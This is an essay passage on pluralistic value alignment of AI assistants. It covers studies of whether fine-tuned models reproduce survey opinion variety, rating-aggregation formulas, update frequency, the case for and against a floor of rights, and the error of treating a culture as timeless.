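Fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested OpinionGPT, a set of small models fine-tuned on Reddit posts by groups such as Germans, women and conservatives. Its answers varied more than those of the original model, and often more than people's, but telling the original model to answer as a member of a group reduced variety. Differences in method may explain why the two studies disagree. Zhang, Xu and Zhang trained on survey answers and always took the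 model's most likely answer, while Williams and colleagues tested a model trained on Reddit posts and drew 500 answers to each question with some randomness.

Williams and colleagues also checked whether values went together in the models as they do in people. For example, if groups that favour obedience also tend to be religious, a model's versions of those groups should show the same link. They calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across ten groups, then compared the models' correlations with the human ones. Two random halves of the survey agreed almost perfectly, at 0.999, but the agreement was only 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for the prompted model. OpinionGPT reproduced these correlations less well than the prompted model, even though it was better at matching answers to single questions. A developer could therefore get the percentages for religion and for political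 participation roughly right and still misrepresent how the two are related, which matters for societies that combine them in unexpected ways.

### Whose values, and from when

Even with a perfect method, a developer would face choices that survey data can't settle, such as whether to represent national averages or communities within nations. National averages are easier to obtain, but the Community Alignment survey found far more variety within countries than between them. Choosing smaller groups reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because communities also contain dissenters.

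Sorensen and colleagues describe one way to make the choice explicit. A jury of n people, or of models that predict their preferences, rates each answer, and a formula combines their ratings, u, into one score:

w = ((1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

The developer sets α, which determines how much a low rating counts. Suppose seven jurors are secular and three are devout. Answer A gets 1.0 from each secular juror and 0.1 from each devout one, while answer B gets 0.6 from everyone. With α at 0, the formula is a plain average and A wins by 0.73 to 0.60. With α at 1, the formula becomes a geometric mean and B wins by 0.60 to 0.50. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the lowest rating, and B wins by 0.60 to 0.10. People who reject trading one value against another would object to any setting of α.

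The developer also has to choose between the values people hold now and those they would endorse on reflection. *Moral Change or Noise?* raises the possibility that a system should follow an average of a person's earlier and later preferences, or something else, rather than either set alone. Reflective values are attractive because people do regret some of their opinions. But nobody has surveyed those values, so a developer may be tempted to forecast them. A developer who thinks Nigerians would become secular with more time and schooling could train a model on that guess and describe the result as respect for their considered views. A safer method is to let people discuss a question, ask them again afterwards, and accept their answers even if they become more traditional.

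Updates should be frequent enough to capture changes in a society's opinions, but not so frequent that the model learns sampling error. India's survey has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the difference between two surveys of that size has a margin of 2.4 × √2, or about 3.4 points. If opinion moves half a point a year, the change takes about seven years to exceed that margin. Annual updates from surveys of this size would mostly reflect sampling error, though a war or a coup could justify an early update.

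Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a way to update alignment with little new data. A system first learns a small set of dimensions along which people's preferences vary, and represents each person as a set of weights on them. A jury of these simulated people then ranks several candidate answers, and a voting rule selects the winner. When values change, developers ask new people a few questions to calculate their weights, without relearning the dimensions. Freedman contrasts this with ProgressGym, which tries to predict where values will go. Because Freedman's method measures changes after they happen, it works equally well whether values advance or reverse.

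The test of the method is less neutral, because each simulated group is less traditional than the one before. In Freedman's simulation, traditionalists made up 75 percent of the sixteenth-century group and half of the twentieth-century one, and progressives made up 70 percent of the twenty-first-century group. This test can't show whether the system can handle a society that becomes more traditional again. Simulating respondents based on India's or Japan's surveys would test that.

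Keeping the dimensions fixed is also a limitation, because new weights can represent a return to older values but not a new outlook that the original dimensions leave out. A jury, too, can only choose among the answers it is given, so if they are all secular, it will choose a secular one even if three jurors are devout.

### The case for a floor of rights

A model that matched a population's opinions would also repeat the cruel ones. If 20 percent of a country thought that a man may beat his wife, the model would defend this in a fifth of its answers to that question. Sorensen and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. They also expect developers to rule out some perspectives, such as hateful ones, when users steer a model.

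Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe a similar proposal, "personalisation within bounds", which lets users adapt a model as long as they don't break certain community values or rules. But a community's rules can change for the worse. With a fixed floor of rights, an assistant would refuse to help a father force his daughter into marriage, or help a mob find people who had left their religion, even if most local people came to approve. Supporters of such a floor can argue that people need this protection most when opinion is turning against them, and that those at risk can't wait for the next round of surveys.

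The objection is that the people who write the floor have so far come from a narrow group. Anthropic's constitution draws partly on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that such lists of principles are generally written without public participation. They also cite Varshney's charge that developers present their own values as universal and impose them on a global audience. If those values are near the secular and self-expressive corner, a floor based on them would push every other society towards that corner and make following a single path a condition of using the product.

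Users also disagree about where the limits should be. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed responses in which 1,500 people in 75 countries described in their own words what they wanted from AI systems. Some asked for guardrails and others rejected them. Only truthfulness came close to majority support, at 49 percent, and people meant different things by it.

This objection is much stronger against a broad floor than a narrow one. A rule against helping with violence and coercion doesn't favour any position on the values map. A devout and patriotic society can respect that rule, and secular communist governments broke it when they persecuted believers. A rule that the model must call homosexuality fully justifiable would favour one position, because that question is one of the ten used to place countries on the map. Developers can reduce the problem by limiting what the assistant helps people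 do to others, while still letting it report opinions that the floor would stop it from acting on.

They can also ask whether they would keep a rule if opinion in rich countries turned against it. If the only argument for the rule is that the world is moving that way, the rule depends on the path of cultural change. An argument that people have a claim not to be beaten or forced into marriage doesn't depend on that path, although it still depends on a moral judgement that some people reject.

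A narrow floor also has a drawback, since it might not protect a girl whose family keeps her out of school by persuasion alone, or a gay man whom no employer will hire. Widening the floor would help them but would also bring in more contested values. Developers can't avoid this trade-off by calling either version neutral, but they can publish the rules and let people in the affected societies challenge them.

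### Treating a culture as timeless

A developer who worries about imposing modern values can end up imposing traditional ones. If she instructs an assistant to respect Jordanian culture, it might tell a Jordanian woman who wants to keep working after marriage that her society expects her to stay at home. Jordanians disagree about whether married women should work, so the assistant would be taking one side while appearing to respect them all.

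Daryani and colleagues point out that social scientists understand culture as something people pass on and revise, not as a fixed property of a nation, and that tests of cultural alignment often neglect this. Reformers take part in that process as much as conservatives do. A Jordanian who argues for women's employment may base her case on Islamic texts or her grandmother's working life rather than on Sweden's example.

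"Traditional" opinions can also be recent. Pakistani support for teaching obedience grew between surveys, so a model that described the current level as ancient custom would get the history wrong. It would also overlook the 51 percent of Pakistanis who did not name obedience. Models' overly collectivist advice for Japan may reflect the same mistake.

Anyone who holds the timeless view has decided in advance that people who want to keep things as they are speak for their society, and anyone who assumes one path has decided the same about people who want change in a particular direction. A developer can test an assistant for both assumptions with two requests from Jordanian women, one who wants help persuading her family to accept her job and one who wants help persuading her sister to quit hers. If the assistant helps one wholeheartedly and lectures the other about her culture or about progress,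 it has taken a side.

When a user asks for advice, the assistant can ask her what she values, and no survey can replace her answer. National figures are more useful when she wants to know how other people are likely to react. The assistant can then give the share on each side, the date of the survey, and whether opinion has recently moved and in which direction. The woman in Lahore could learn how many Pakistanis her age favour arranged marriage without being told that her parents are behind the times or that she is betraying her culture.
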